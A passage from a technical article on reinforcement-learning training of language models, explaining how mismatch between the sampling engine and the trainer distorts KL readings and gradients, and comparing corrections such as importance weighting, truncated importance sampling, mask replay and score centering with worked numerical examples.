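| `kl` | k1, averaged over tokens | 0 | A sign, which can expose wrong log-probabilities |
| `k3_kl` | k3, averaged over tokens | 0 | Less noise near zero |
| `log_ppl_diff` | k1 averaged within each response, then over responses | 0 | Equal weight for short and long responses |
| `log_ppl_abs_diff` | The same, using each response's absolute value | 0 | No cancellation between responses |
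| `chi2_token` | Mean of ρ², minus 1 | 0 | Sensitivity to tokens the trainer finds far more probable |
| `chi2_seq` | A whole-response version of `chi2_token` | 0 | Mismatch accumulated over a response |
| Effective sample size | (mean w)² / mean w² | 1 | The share of the batch that remains useful after weighting |

The "ppl" in two of the names stands for perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. Both frameworks also log the largest and smallest perplexity gap in the batch, which helps find the response with the worst mismatch. If `kl` and `log_ppl_diff` differ by more than noise, the mismatch probably depends on response length. In verl's code, a positive gap means the trainer gives the text a lower probability, but the formula in Li's usage guide has the opposite sign.

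Subtracting `kl` from `k3_kl` gives the mean of ρ minus 1, which should be zero within noise. This check is useful in verl because verl logs the mean weight only when importance weighting is on, and computes it after capping. The mean of ρ² can also reveal missing tokens. If the engine keeps 95% of the probability and renormalises but the trainer does not, `chi2_token` (the mean of ρ² minus 1) is 0.95² − 1 ≈ −0.10, although a true χ² divergence is never negative.

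verl and ms-swift compute `chi2_seq` differently. verl multiplies the token ratios over a response and squares the product, while ms-swift squares their geometric mean. Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens, the log-probability differences are independent and normally distributed, and the KL is 0.001 nats per token. The expected value is then 6.4 in verl and −0.002 in ms-swift. verl's version becomes erratic for long responses because a few responses dominate the average.

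The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high, because verl computes it from weights capped at 2 by default. If 0.1% of tokens had a ratio of 100 and the rest about 0.9, the effective sample size would be 0.09 without the cap but above 0.99 with it.

Sample alert code in Li's guide warns when the KL exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, `chi2_token` exceeds 1, the effective sample size falls below 0.3, the standard deviation of the weights exceeds 1, or the mean weight is below 0.5 or above 2. These limits are too loose for a test with identical weights, because the offset from top-p 0.95 would not trigger any of the warnings. For this test, the alarm level should be based on the measured floor and its standard error.

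## Correcting the reading by recomputation and importance weights

A test with identical policies can reveal mismatched settings, but a team may deliberately use top-p or a lower sampling temperature during training, and nearly every pipeline has rounding differences. The KL to reference then needs a correction. Recomputation corrects the log-probabilities used in the estimator, and importance weights correct how much each token counts in the average.

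### Recomputation

With recomputation, the trainer computes the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under both the policy and the reference, instead of using the engine's values. Both models then run through the same software, at the same temperature and over the full vocabulary, so two identical models give a KL reading of zero again.

Recomputation removes part of the error in the running example, where the true KL is 0.094 nats. If the policy's processed log-probabilities come from an engine that samples at T = 0.5, recomputation lowers k1 from 0.430 to 0.289 nats. With top-k 2 at temperature 1, it lowers k1 from 0.395 to 0.233 nats.

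Recomputation doesn't remove all of the error because the tokens still come from μ, so the mean of k1 is KL(μ‖ref) − KL(μ‖π) instead of KL(π‖ref). It is usually enough when μ and π differ only by rounding, but not when the sampler uses a different temperature or truncates the distribution.

Recomputation requires a forward pass through the policy, according to Li's verl notes. PPO and GRPO trainers that don't use bypass mode already run this pass to get the old policy's probabilities. The pass also tends to take a small part of the total training time. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), who built FlashRL to speed up generation, report that generating text took about 70% of the training time for a 32B model, which left about 30% for all of the trainer's work.

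### Weighting individual tokens

An importance weight makes up for the sampler drawing a token too often or too rarely. For a token y, it is w(y) = π(y)/μ(y), with the numerator from the trainer and the denominator from the engine. If k is any of the estimators, its weighted mean is

Σ μ(v) · [π(v)/μ(v)] · k(v) = Σ π(v) · k(v).

The right-hand side is the mean under the policy, which for k1 and k3 is KL(π‖ref). The cancellation works only for tokens that the sampler can draw, and it requires processed log-probabilities from the engine, not raw ones.

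At T = 0.5, the sampler gives tokens A to D probabilities of 0.828, 0.144, 0.023 and 0.006. Their importance weights are 0.725, 1.74, 4.35 and 8.70. The sampler draws D about once in 174 tokens instead of once in 20, so each D counts 8.7 times. The weighted means of k1 and k3 both equal the true KL, 0.0937.

The correction adds noise because a few rare tokens now account for much of the average. The standard deviation of k1 rises from 0.413 on correctly sampled tokens to 0.704, and that of k3 from 0.092 to 0.275. Reaching a standard error of a tenth of the true KL takes about 5,600 tokens with k1 instead of 1,900, and about 860 with k3 instead of 100. The effective sample size, 57% here, understates the added noise because it depends only on the weights, and in this example the largest weights fall on the tokens with the largest estimator values.

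Trainers usually limit the noise by capping the weights, which introduces a bias. These are the mean readings in the running example with recomputed log-probabilities:

| Weights | k1 at T = 0.5 | k3 at T = 0.5 | k1 with top-k 2 | k3 with top-k 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.071 | 0.233 | 0.056 |
| Capped at 2 | 0.158 | 0.065 | 0.198 | 0.048 |
| Full | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.198 | 0.048 |

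A cap of 2 reduces the weights of C and D. Both have a negative k1, so the weighted mean of k1 rises to 0.158, a bias of 0.064. The cap also cuts the standard deviation to 0.341, about half its uncapped value, but over 10,000 tokens the standard error is only 0.003, far smaller than the bias. A cap that suits a noisy gradient can therefore be much too low for a chart that averages many tokens. Li gives 1.5 to 5 as the typical range for token-level caps. In the example, the weighted mean is 0.174 with a cap of 1.5 and 0.108 with a cap of 5.

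For k3, capping the weights at 2 is worse than using no weights. Tokens C and D have the largest k3, and the policy gives them 15% of the probability, but after capping they count for less than 6%.

A higher sampling temperature is easier to correct for. At T = 2, the largest weight in the example is 1.41, so a cap of 2 has no effect and both estimators recover the true KL.

These weights are for the KL to the reference policy. For the update KL, the numerator of the weight should be π_old, the policy before the gradient steps. The sampler–trainer KL should not be weighted, because it is an average over the sampler's own tokens. Weighting its k1 by π/μ would give −KL(π‖μ), which has the wrong sign and the two distributions swapped.

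### Discarded tokens and a lower bound

Importance weights cannot restore tokens that truncation has removed. With top-k 2, the sampler draws only A and B, and each has a weight of 0.85, the probability mass kept. The weighted k1 is 0.60 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.182 = 0.198 nats. This is closer to the true KL than the unweighted 0.233, but still more than twice the true value because it omits the −0.104 nats contributed by C and D.

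The weighted k3 is 0.048, which is further from the truth than the unweighted 0.056. But it has a useful property: its mean can never exceed the true KL at that prefix. The proof is short. If S is the set of surviving tokens, the weighted mean is

Σ π(v) · k3(v), summed over v in S.

The same sum over the whole vocabulary is KL(π‖ref), because k3 is unbiased when the tokens come from the policy. The two sums differ by the terms for the discarded tokens. None of those terms is negative, since k3 never is, so

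weighted mean of k3 = KL(π‖ref) − Σ π(v) · k3(v), summed over v not in S, ≤ KL(π‖ref).

In the example, the discarded terms contribute 0.15 × 0.307 = 0.046, which added to 0.048 gives 0.094. Capping the weights preserves the bound because it only shrinks non-negative terms.

k1 gives no such guarantee because the discarded terms can have either sign. With the policy and reference exchanged, the true KL is 0.100 and the weighted k1 is −0.107, while the weighted k3 is 0.043.

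Unweighted k3 can also exceed the true KL. Suppose the reference is (0.40, 0.45, 0.10, 0.05), so that it differs from the policy only on A and B. The true KL is 0.096. With top-k set to 2, the weighted k3 is also 0.096, but the unweighted k3 is 0.113.

The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example of a blocked end token, where the true KL was 3.82 nats, the weighted k3 is only 0.66. A high weighted k3 is good evidence that the policy has drifted, but a low one doesn't rule out drift. The bound applies to the expected value, so noise can push the average of a small batch above the true KL.

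verl has an option that divides the weights by their batch average, which makes their mean exactly 1. With top-k 2, every weight is 0.85, so this division makes them all 1 and brings back the unweighted readings of 0.233 and 0.056. It cancels the correction and removes the guarantee. The kept mass varies between positions in a real response, so the effect will be less clean, but normalised weights still don't give a lower bound.

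### DeepSeek-V3.2's weighted penalty

*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses weighted k3 as a training penalty. GRPO takes several gradient steps on one batch, so the policy soon differs from the old policy, π_old, that the formula treats as the source of the tokens. The penalty for a token y is

[π(y)/π_old(y)] · [ref(y)/π(y) − 1 − log(ref(y)/π(y))].

The first bracket is the importance weight and the second is k3. The weight corrects both the value and the gradient of the penalty. Tang and Munos found that without the weight, the derivative of k3 points, on average, along the gradient of the reversed KL.

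To see why, multiply out the brackets. The penalty becomes

[ref(y) − π(y) + π(y) · log(π(y)/ref(y))] / π_old(y).

The reference and the old policy are fixed, so the trainer differentiates only with respect to π. The derivative of −π cancels one of the two terms from π log π, leaving ∇π(y) · log(π(y)/ref(y)) / π_old(y). Averaging over tokens drawn from π_old removes the denominator and gives Σ ∇π(v) · log(π(v)/ref(v)), the gradient of KL(π‖ref) at that prefix. This gradient doesn't include the policy's effect on which prefixes occur.

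The difference matters most for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference. Plain k3 multiplies the gradient of log π(y) by 1 − ref(y)/π(y). If the policy gives a token a hundredth of the reference's probability, this factor is −99, and its magnitude grows without limit as the policy's probability falls further. The weighted version instead multiplies the gradient by the weight times log(π(y)/ref(y)), and the log term here is about −4.6. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that the large factors in plain k3 produce noisy updates that gradually degrade sample quality and destabilise training. It also reports that the best penalty strength depends on the domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

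In practice, the formula's correction depends on where π_old comes from. If the trainer recomputes π_old over the full vocabulary at temperature 1, every weight is 1 before the first gradient step. Later weights correct only for the updates, so the effects of sampling temperature and truncation stay in the penalty. If π_old is the engine's processed probability, the weights also correct for temperature, but truncation still leaves the lower bound described above.

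### Summing over the vocabulary

The trainer can avoid the sampled token altogether by computing the KL between the two next-token distributions at each prefix. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, analyse this estimator. For every prefix in a sampled response, it computes

Σ π(v) · log(π(v)/ref(v)), summed over the whole vocabulary,

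and then adds up the results along the response. In the running example, each such sum is 0.0937 whatever the temperature or truncation, because it includes every token with its correct probability. It also needs no log-probabilities from the engine.

If the responses come from the policy, the exact sums give an unbiased estimate of the KL, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than k1's. They tested it on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, with 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The KL was 6.76 nats per response. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 0.11 for the exact sums, so the exact sums need about half as many responses for the same precision. The remaining noise comes from sampling the prefixes.

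In the same experiment, k3 applied to the probability ratio of a whole response averaged 6.28 instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability. Some sampled reviews were far more probable under the original model than under the fine-tuned one, which made the ratio in k3 enormous. This is a reason to compute k3 for each token and sum the values, as most trainers do.

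They also used the exact sums for the gradient of a KL penalty. Across five runs, reward and KL varied less than with the sampled version. They then trained 18 models with each method. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the exact sums, as were 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. The models were small by current standards, and it is not clear that the gain would be as large elsewhere.

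The extra computation is minor. To produce the logits, a model already multiplies a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers by a matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry, and the KL adds only a few operations per entry. Memory is more of a problem. For 10,000 positions and a vocabulary of 150,000, one model's logits take 6 GB in FP32. A trainer that only charts the KL can process the positions in small groups and keep just the sums.

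### Prefixes and sequence weights

Exact sums remove the error at each position, but the average still depends on which positions the sampler reaches. Suppose the policy starts a response with token X 80% of the time and token Y 20% of the time. The KL to reference at the next position is 0.02 nats after X and 0.50 nats after Y, so the mean at that position is 0.116 nats. A sampler at T = 0.5 starts with Y only 5.9% of the time, so the exact sums average 0.048 nats, less than half the true value. An importance weight on the second token doesn't correct this, because the error comes from how the first token was sampled.

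Weighting the prefix corrects this. The first token's weight is 0.85 for X and 3.4 for Y, and multiplying each exact sum by the corresponding weight restores the mean to 0.116. At later positions, the prefix weight is the product of the weights of all earlier tokens. If the trainer uses k1 or k3 instead of the exact sum, the product must also include the current token's weight.

Amini and colleagues write the correction with one weight for the whole response, π(response)/μ(response). This is also unbiased, but it multiplies the terms at early positions by the weights of later tokens. Those weights average 1 given the prefix, so they only add noise. For a mean per token, the trainer has to weight the token count in the same way, since μ may also produce shorter or longer responses than π.

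Sequence weights can have very high variance. In the running example, the mean square of one token's weight is 1.74 at T = 0.5. If every position were like this and independent of the others, the mean square of the sequence weight would be about 250 after 10 tokens and 10²⁴ after 100. Rounding alone is enough to make the variance high in long responses. If the sampler–trainer KL is 0.001 nats per token and the log-ratios are normally distributed, the mean square is 7.4 for a 1,000-token response and about 5 × 10⁸ for a 10,000-token one.

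In the 10,000-token case, the typical weight is about 1/22,000, and the mean is 1 only because a very small number of responses have huge weights. A batch of a few hundred responses will probably contain none of them. Under the same assumptions, capping the weights at 2 lowers their mean to 0.65 at 1,000 tokens and 0.04 at 10,000, so a KL weighted this way would be much too low. Dividing by the mean capped weight corrects the scale but doesn't restore the influence of the responses whose weights were capped.

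Truncation makes sequence weights even less useful. In the earlier example of top-p 0.95 over 1,000 tokens, every response would have a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³, and the weighted KL would be practically zero for any policy.

Li and Liu (2025) compare token and sequence weights as corrections for the training gradient. They show that token weights leave a bias of order n²Δ, where n is the response length and Δ is the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the sampler and the policy at any position. One factor of n arises because small differences accumulate along the prefix, and the other because the gradient adds up n positions. Full sequence weights have no bias, but their variance can grow exponentially with n, so Li and Liu favour capping them as a compromise.

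Their argument is about worst cases. If the KL is 0.001 nats per token, the total variation distance at each token is at most 0.022, so the accumulated difference could in theory reach its maximum of 1 after 45 tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of older error bounds, which grow with the square of the response length n and are not useful for long responses. They derive bounds that grow with n^1.5 and with n. These depend on the largest KL at any single token in the sequence, which PPO's token-by-token clipping cannot control.

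Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, defend token-level weights as an approximation that is good only when both the rounding mismatch and the lag from old weights are small. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ with a small δ, the product of the ratios over a response is approximately 1 plus the sum of the δs. Token-level weights keep that sum and ignore the products of different δs.

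Token weights can therefore correct a KL chart reasonably well when the mismatch is small, but neither kind of weight can fully correct long responses sampled at a very different temperature. In that case, a modest batch of fresh responses sampled at temperature 1 without truncation will give a better reading than any reweighting of the production samples.

### Truncated importance sampling in training

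The policy gradient has the same problem as the KL reading. The trainer differentiates its own log-probabilities but averages over tokens that the engine drew. Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS) to correct this. It multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by

min( π_old(y)/μ(y), C ),

where π_old is the trainer's recomputed probability under the weights that generated the batch, and C is the cap. Several frameworks had adopted the method within weeks, including verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

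*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes the TIS ratio from the ratio already in PPO. PPO's ratio, π/π_old, measures how far the policy has moved since the start of the batch, and clipping stops the update from pushing that ratio much beyond a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. The TIS ratio compares the probabilities that two programs compute from the same weights, and a trainer can use both ratios. As the textbook describes it, the TIS weight multiplies the policy-gradient loss, so switching TIS on doesn't by itself correct a KL chart or a separate KL penalty.

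Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, compared TIS with three alternatives, using PPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. Only TIS worked consistently. They explain the failures as follows:

- Recomputation alone ignores the engine's probabilities, and the mismatch can make the policy's entropy collapse.
- Putting the engine's probability directly into PPO's ratio, as bypass mode does, confuses two purposes. If the programs disagree by 0.3 in log-probability, the ratio is already 1.35 before the policy has moved. PPO may then clip the token and ignore it.
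- Full importance weights are occasionally so large that they amplify the noise in the gradient and make training unstable.

The benefit of TIS depends on how large the mismatch is. It improved training for Qwen2.5-32B, where the engine and trainer disagreed completely on some tokens. In a 1.5B model with smaller differences, TIS did not always help, but it did no harm. The mismatch may also be negligible on easy tasks, as it seemed to be for a 32B model trained on GSM8K.

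Liu and colleagues tested TIS under a larger mismatch by generating text with 8-bit versions of the model while the trainer stayed at BF16, which speeds up generation but widens the gap between the two programs. The sampler–trainer KL was higher with INT8 than with FP8. Without TIS, accuracy dropped well below that of BF16 generation. With TIS, it matched BF16 generation that also used TIS and beat BF16 generation without it. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists later systems that combine similar corrections with generation that uses less compute, including one that adjusts the strength of the weights in each batch according to the effective sample size.

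Other groups have had less success. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), capping or masking the importance weights sometimes only postponed the collapse. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a run with sequence-level TIS that collapsed after a brief spike in the gradient norm. That run had both numerical mismatch and a sampler two steps behind the trainer, so it doesn't show that TIS fails against rounding alone.

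### Rejection, and a comparison with zero mismatch

A trainer can reject a token or the whole response instead of reducing a large weight. Li recommends this for severe mismatches, where the responses with the largest weights are more likely to be garbage than useful examples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* rejects a response only if it scored below average for its prompt and the mean of log(π_old/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. π_old is the probability the engine returned, so both rounding and policy updates affect the filter.

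A threshold on the product of the token ratios rejects long responses more often. In Li's example, a ratio of 1.1 at every token gives a product of 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,800 after 100, so only the short response is kept. Real ratios average 1 over the sampler's tokens and would not stay at 1.1, but their product still varies more as the response gets longer. Li instead proposes using the geometric mean of the ratios, which doesn't grow with length. The mean can serve as a filter but isn't a valid importance weight, because multiplying by it doesn't turn an average over the sampler's responses into one over the policy's.

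Rejection can also change the KL reading. In verl, rejection edits the mask that marks which tokens count. If a pipeline averages the KL over the edited mask, a stricter threshold lowers the sampler–trainer KL even though the engine and trainer agree no better than before. The pipeline should therefore average the KL over the original mask and log the share of rejected tokens separately.

How much of the damage a correction repairs is usually hard to tell, because nobody knows how the run would have gone without the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides a mismatch-free run for comparison, using VeXact, an inference engine that matches the FSDP trainer bit for bit. The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact and fell to about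 0.4 with vLLM in bypass mode. With vLLM and recomputation, it eventually collapsed to almost zero, after a long decline that was not visible in the update KL at first.

The experiments then tested four corrections on top of vLLM. Two only rejected whole responses, based on k3 summed over the response. The first computed k3 between the trainer's old policy and the engine's, which isolates the numerical mismatch. It worked better than the second, which compared the current policy with the engine's and so also included the policy's intended movement. The other two combined the first kind of rejection with TIS and came closest to the VeXact run. Using k1 or k3 for the rejection score made little difference.

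The combination probably succeeded because the two methods address different errors. TIS limits extreme ratios on single tokens, which may hardly affect the total for a response. Rejection removes responses in which many small differences have added up. But none of the four runs used TIS alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much each method contributed. The thresholds came from earlier work, and other models or tasks could need different ones.

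Both methods also discard information, and neither makes the two programs agree. This matters because the trainer improves its own version of the model, while the engine's version generates the next batch. In the first ten steps of a bypass run on GSM8K, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction from what the reward should have produced, compared with none under VeXact.

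## Making the sampler and the trainer agree

Importance weights become noisy when the mismatch is large, and they can't account for tokens the sampler never draws. A more direct fix is to make the trainer score tokens under the distribution the engine drew them from. Three methods deal with the sampling settings: sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, dividing the trainer's logits by the sampling temperature, and restricting the trainer to the tokens that survived truncation. Bitwise alignment deals with rounding, so a pipeline may need it as well as one of the other methods.

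The choice of method changes what the KL to reference measures. These are the k1 readings in the running example, where KL(π‖ref) is 0.094 nats:

| Sampler | Trainer | Quantity measured | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | Scores both models at 1 | KL(π‖ref) | 0.094 |
| T = 0.5 | Divides both models' logits by 0.5 | KL(π_T‖ref_T) | 0.207 |
| Top-k 2 | Renormalises both models | KL(π_S‖ref_S) | 0.038 |
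| Top-k 2 | Renormalises only the policy | KL(π_S‖ref) | 0.395 |
| T = 0.5 and top-k 2 | Applies both settings to both models | KL(π_T,S‖ref_T,S) | 0.112 |

S is the set of tokens the sampler kept, and π_S and ref_S are the two models rescaled over that set. k3 has the same mean as k1 in every row except the fourth, where k3 averages 0.095, which is close to the true KL only by coincidence.

### Plain sampling and matched temperature

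Of these options, only sampling at temperature 1 without truncation measures KL(π‖ref) itself. It also needs no extra code in the trainer. However, the engine occasionally draws a very improbable token, which is why DeepSeek truncates.

Inherited generation settings can still turn on truncation. According to the framework survey in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, the reinforcement learning client in Megatron-LM doesn't send a top-k value, so Qwen3 models use their default of 20. Sending every sampling setting explicitly is safer.

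If the team wants a different temperature, the trainer can divide both models' logits by T before the softmax. The reading is then the KL between the tempered distributions, so the limits on comparing runs described earlier apply.

### Replaying the sampling mask

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes Keep Sampling Mask, a method for handling truncation. The engine records which tokens survived truncation at each position. The trainer then sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the probabilities of the kept tokens by their total, Z. It applies the recorded mask to the current policy, so the old and current policies always choose from the same tokens.

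A mask with one bit for each of 152,000 vocabulary entries takes 19 KB per token, or more than 600 GB for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. If top-k limits the number of kept tokens to 20, storing their IDs at four bytes each takes less than 3 GB for the same batch. Top-p alone sets no such limit, and it can keep thousands of tokens where the policy's distribution is spread out.

The trainer can avoid this storage by applying the same top-k and top-p rules to its own logits. NVIDIA's documentation page *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils* describes how NeMo RL does this. The trainer takes the engine's temperature, top-k and top-p, filters the logits and blocks gradients through the discarded tokens. Top-p requires sorting the vocabulary at every position, so the code processes 256 positions at a time to save memory.

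Replaying the set is more exact than recomputing it, because a recomputed set can differ from the one the sampler used. Rounding can move a token across the boundary, as it did for about 0.06% of tokens in the runs described earlier. The set can also change after a gradient step if the trainer recomputes it from the updated policy.

With either method, the sampler–trainer KL compares two truncated distributions. If the engine returns processed log-probabilities, the reading drops back to the level set by rounding error. The update KL then compares the truncated policy before and after the gradient steps. With a fixed mask, renormalisation removes any shift in probability between the kept and discarded tokens, so the update KL doesn't measure it.

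### What to do with the reference

When the trainer renormalises both models, the KL to reference also measures only how they divide probability among the kept tokens, so it misses differences in how much probability they give the excluded ones. Renormalising both does ensure that identical models give a reading of exactly zero, and that k1 and k3 are both unbiased estimators of KL(π_S‖ref_S).

The full KL splits into three parts. Let Z_ref be the probability that the reference gives to the kept tokens, and let D be the set of discarded tokens. Then

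KL(π‖ref) = Z · KL(π_S‖ref_S) + B + (1 − Z) · KL(π_D‖ref_D),

where

B = Z · log(Z/Z_ref) + (1 − Z) · log((1 − Z)/(1 − Z_ref)).

B measures how differently the models divide probability between the kept set and everything else. With top-k 2 in the running example, the three parts are 0.033, 0.061 (B) and 0. The renormalised reading leaves out B, so it misses about two-thirds of the drift.

The omission is worst when the reference gives the kept tokens very little probability. Suppose the policy still has probabilities (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) but the reference has (0.006, 0.0025, 0.5, 0.4915). A and B are each 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and the true KL is 3.64 nats. But the ratio of A's probability to B's is the same in both models, so renormalising over A and B, the two tokens that top-k 2 keeps, makes the distributions identical and the KL reading zero.

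When top-p keeps only one token, the KL reading is always zero, because both renormalised models assign that token a probability of 1. For example, if the policy gives a token 0.96 and the reference gives it 0.05, top-p 0.95 keeps only that token, and the reading is zero although the true KL is at least 2.71 nats. In the 9B-parameter model studied in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, the top token's probability alone exceeded a top-p threshold of 0.95 at 60% of positions.

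Leaving the reference unnormalised makes this drift visible but brings back the offset. The reading is then

KL(π_S‖ref) = KL(π_S‖ref_S) − log Z_ref.

In the example with a true KL of 3.64, that is 4.77 nats. *DeepSeek-V3.2* specifies the mask for the old and current policies but not for the reference, so a team that copies the method has to decide whether to mask the reference too.

Renormalising both models and logging B separately is better. The trainer already computes full-vocabulary logits for both models, so it can compute Z and Z_ref by summing each model's probabilities over the recorded set. It then needs to store only the sampled token's log-probability and the kept mass from each model, instead of 150,000 values per position. Adding B to Z · KL(π_S‖ref_S) gives a lower bound on the true KL at that prefix, because the missing third part can't be negative. This bound is always at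 least as tight as the weighted k3 bound from the previous section. In the example of a blocked end token, weighted k3 gave 0.66 nats, and this bound gives the full 3.82.

If there is enough memory, computing the exact sum over the vocabulary is even simpler and includes the third part. In both cases, the average is over prefixes that the truncated sampler generated.

The choice also affects a KL penalty, and the effect depends on where the trainer applies the penalty. If the trainer differentiates the exact KL at a prefix with the mask held fixed, renormalising the reference doesn't change the gradient, because the two versions differ only by −log Z_ref, which doesn't depend on the policy's weights. Neither version penalises a shift of probability from discarded tokens to kept ones. If the trainer instead subtracts the KL from the reward, −log Z_ref lowers the scores of some responses relative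 to others. Renormalising both models removes that difference, but if the policy's kept sets shrink to single tokens, the policy can then become very different from the reference without incurring a penalty.

### Score centering

Mask replay also changes the training gradient. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) arrive at a closely related correction from a different starting point, asking why reinforcement learning is sensitive to small mismatches when supervised fine-tuning can use text from an entirely different model.

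Their answer concerns the score, which is the gradient of a token's log-probability. Averaged over tokens from the policy, the score is zero. If every response earns the same reward, the average update is therefore also zero, as it should be when the reward contains no information. Averaged over tokens from a different sampler, the score is generally not zero. The average update at a prefix then has two parts:

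average of (reward × score) = average reward × average score + covariance of reward and score.

The covariance between reward and score contains the learning signal. The other part of the gradient is the average reward times the average score, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* shows that the average score is the negative gradient of KL(μ‖π), so a positive average reward pulls the policy π toward the sampler μ and a negative one pushes it away.

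With top-k 2 in the running example, the average score with respect to the four logits is μ − π, or (0.106, 0.044, −0.10, −0.05). A constant reward of +1 would therefore raise the logits of A and B and lower those of C and D, even though every token earned the same reward. This error can build up because the engine loads the new weights and truncates again, which changes the distribution the policy is moving toward. If the sampler were fixed, the policy would settle near it and the error would do little harm.

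Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, reduces drift but doesn't remove it. Drift occurs at individual prefixes, and a prefix that usually leads to a correct answer still has an above-average expected reward.

Score centering subtracts the average score under the sampler from each token's score, so the drift at every prefix becomes zero. For a truncated sampler, this gives exactly the same gradient as renormalisation. The proof takes two lines. Renormalising subtracts ∇log Z from the score, and

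∇log Z = Σ ∇π(v)/Z = Σ μ(v) · ∇log π(v), summed over v in S,

which is the average score under μ. In a numerical check on a small model, *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* found that the two implementations' gradients agreed to about three parts in a million.

The KL readings can still differ, because score centering changes the gradient but not the log-probabilities that the trainer logs. With top-k 2 and score centering, scoring both models over the full vocabulary still gives 0.233 with k1 and 0.056 with k3. Renormalising both models gives 0.038 with either estimator. Two runs could therefore make identical updates but show different KL curves.

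Unlike mask replay, score centering also corrects mismatch caused by rounding or by samplers that use low-precision numbers. It needs the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which would take about 20 TB to store for a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin instead record the probabilities of the 128 most probable tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's distribution, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. This matched the full version in all their tests and kept running time within 1% of the other methods.

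They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems, with the trainer in BF16 and the sampler at three levels of lower precision:

- With an FP8 sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems.
- When the sampler also stored its intermediate attention results in 4-bit floating point, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. Score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%.
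- With an INT8 sampler and 4-bit integer storage, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

Score centering alone did less well when a 0.6B model's sampler received new weights only every 64 steps. Combining it with importance weights worked best there, probably because the covariance still comes from the sampler's distribution and the weights partly correct for that. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatches severe so that differences would appear within a few hundred steps. They argue that a mild mismatch accumulates in the same way over a longer run. This is plausible, but their short runs don't test it directly.

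### Training with and without the correction

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, an October 2026 preprint by Wang, Steeves and Liu, tests the effect of truncation alone. Its training runs had no KL term, so they provide evidence about training but not directly about KL readings.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-2B and the reasoning model MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B on problems from the MATH dataset. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct served as a check on a second model family. The main truncated sampler used top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95 at temperature 1. Other runs used top-p 0.99 or 0.8, or untruncated sampling at temperature 0.7, 1 or 1.2.

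The 2B experiments compared two ways of handling responses that hit the length limit. One counted them as failures, and the other left them out of the loss. The choice changes the average reward per token after the group average is subtracted. Long responses fail more often and contain more tokens, so counting those that hit the limit as failures makes the per-token average negative and pushes the policy away from the truncated sampler. The policy becomes flatter and its entropy rises. Leaving those responses out makes the per-token average positive, and entropy falls.

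Under truncated sampling, the two rules' entropy trends differed by 0.021 nats per step. With plain sampling and renormalisation, the difference was 3% and 4% of that size, respectively, with the opposite sign or close to zero. Exact token-level importance weights left 98% of the original difference, because after truncation every kept token at a position has the same weight, Z, the probability mass kept there. Weighting therefore multiplies the drift by Z without changing its direction, and Z averaged 0.99.

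Unlike top-p sampling, temperature sampling can still draw every token, so exact importance weights remove the drift it causes. Dividing the trainer's logits by the sampling temperature also works. At a temperature of 0.7, this reduced the difference between the two rules to 2% of its uncorrected size.

The 9B runs measured accuracy after ten steps. They started from a model that had already trained for 20 steps with truncated sampling and no correction, and whose accuracy on held-out problems was 78.7%. These results are averages over four random seeds:

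| Training setup | Held-out accuracy | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated, no correction | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Truncated, average reward per token set to zero | 83.5% | +0.016 |
| Truncated, trainer renormalises | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| Plain sampling | 84.0% | +0.007 |

Renormalisation gained 8.8 percentage points over the uncorrected setup, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 15.1. Some of that gain may be recovery from damage done in the first 20 steps. Plain sampling did just as well, so these runs give no reason to prefer truncation with a correction over no truncation. Ten steps on mathematics problems can't rule out a benefit elsewhere, such as the more consistent language that *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports.

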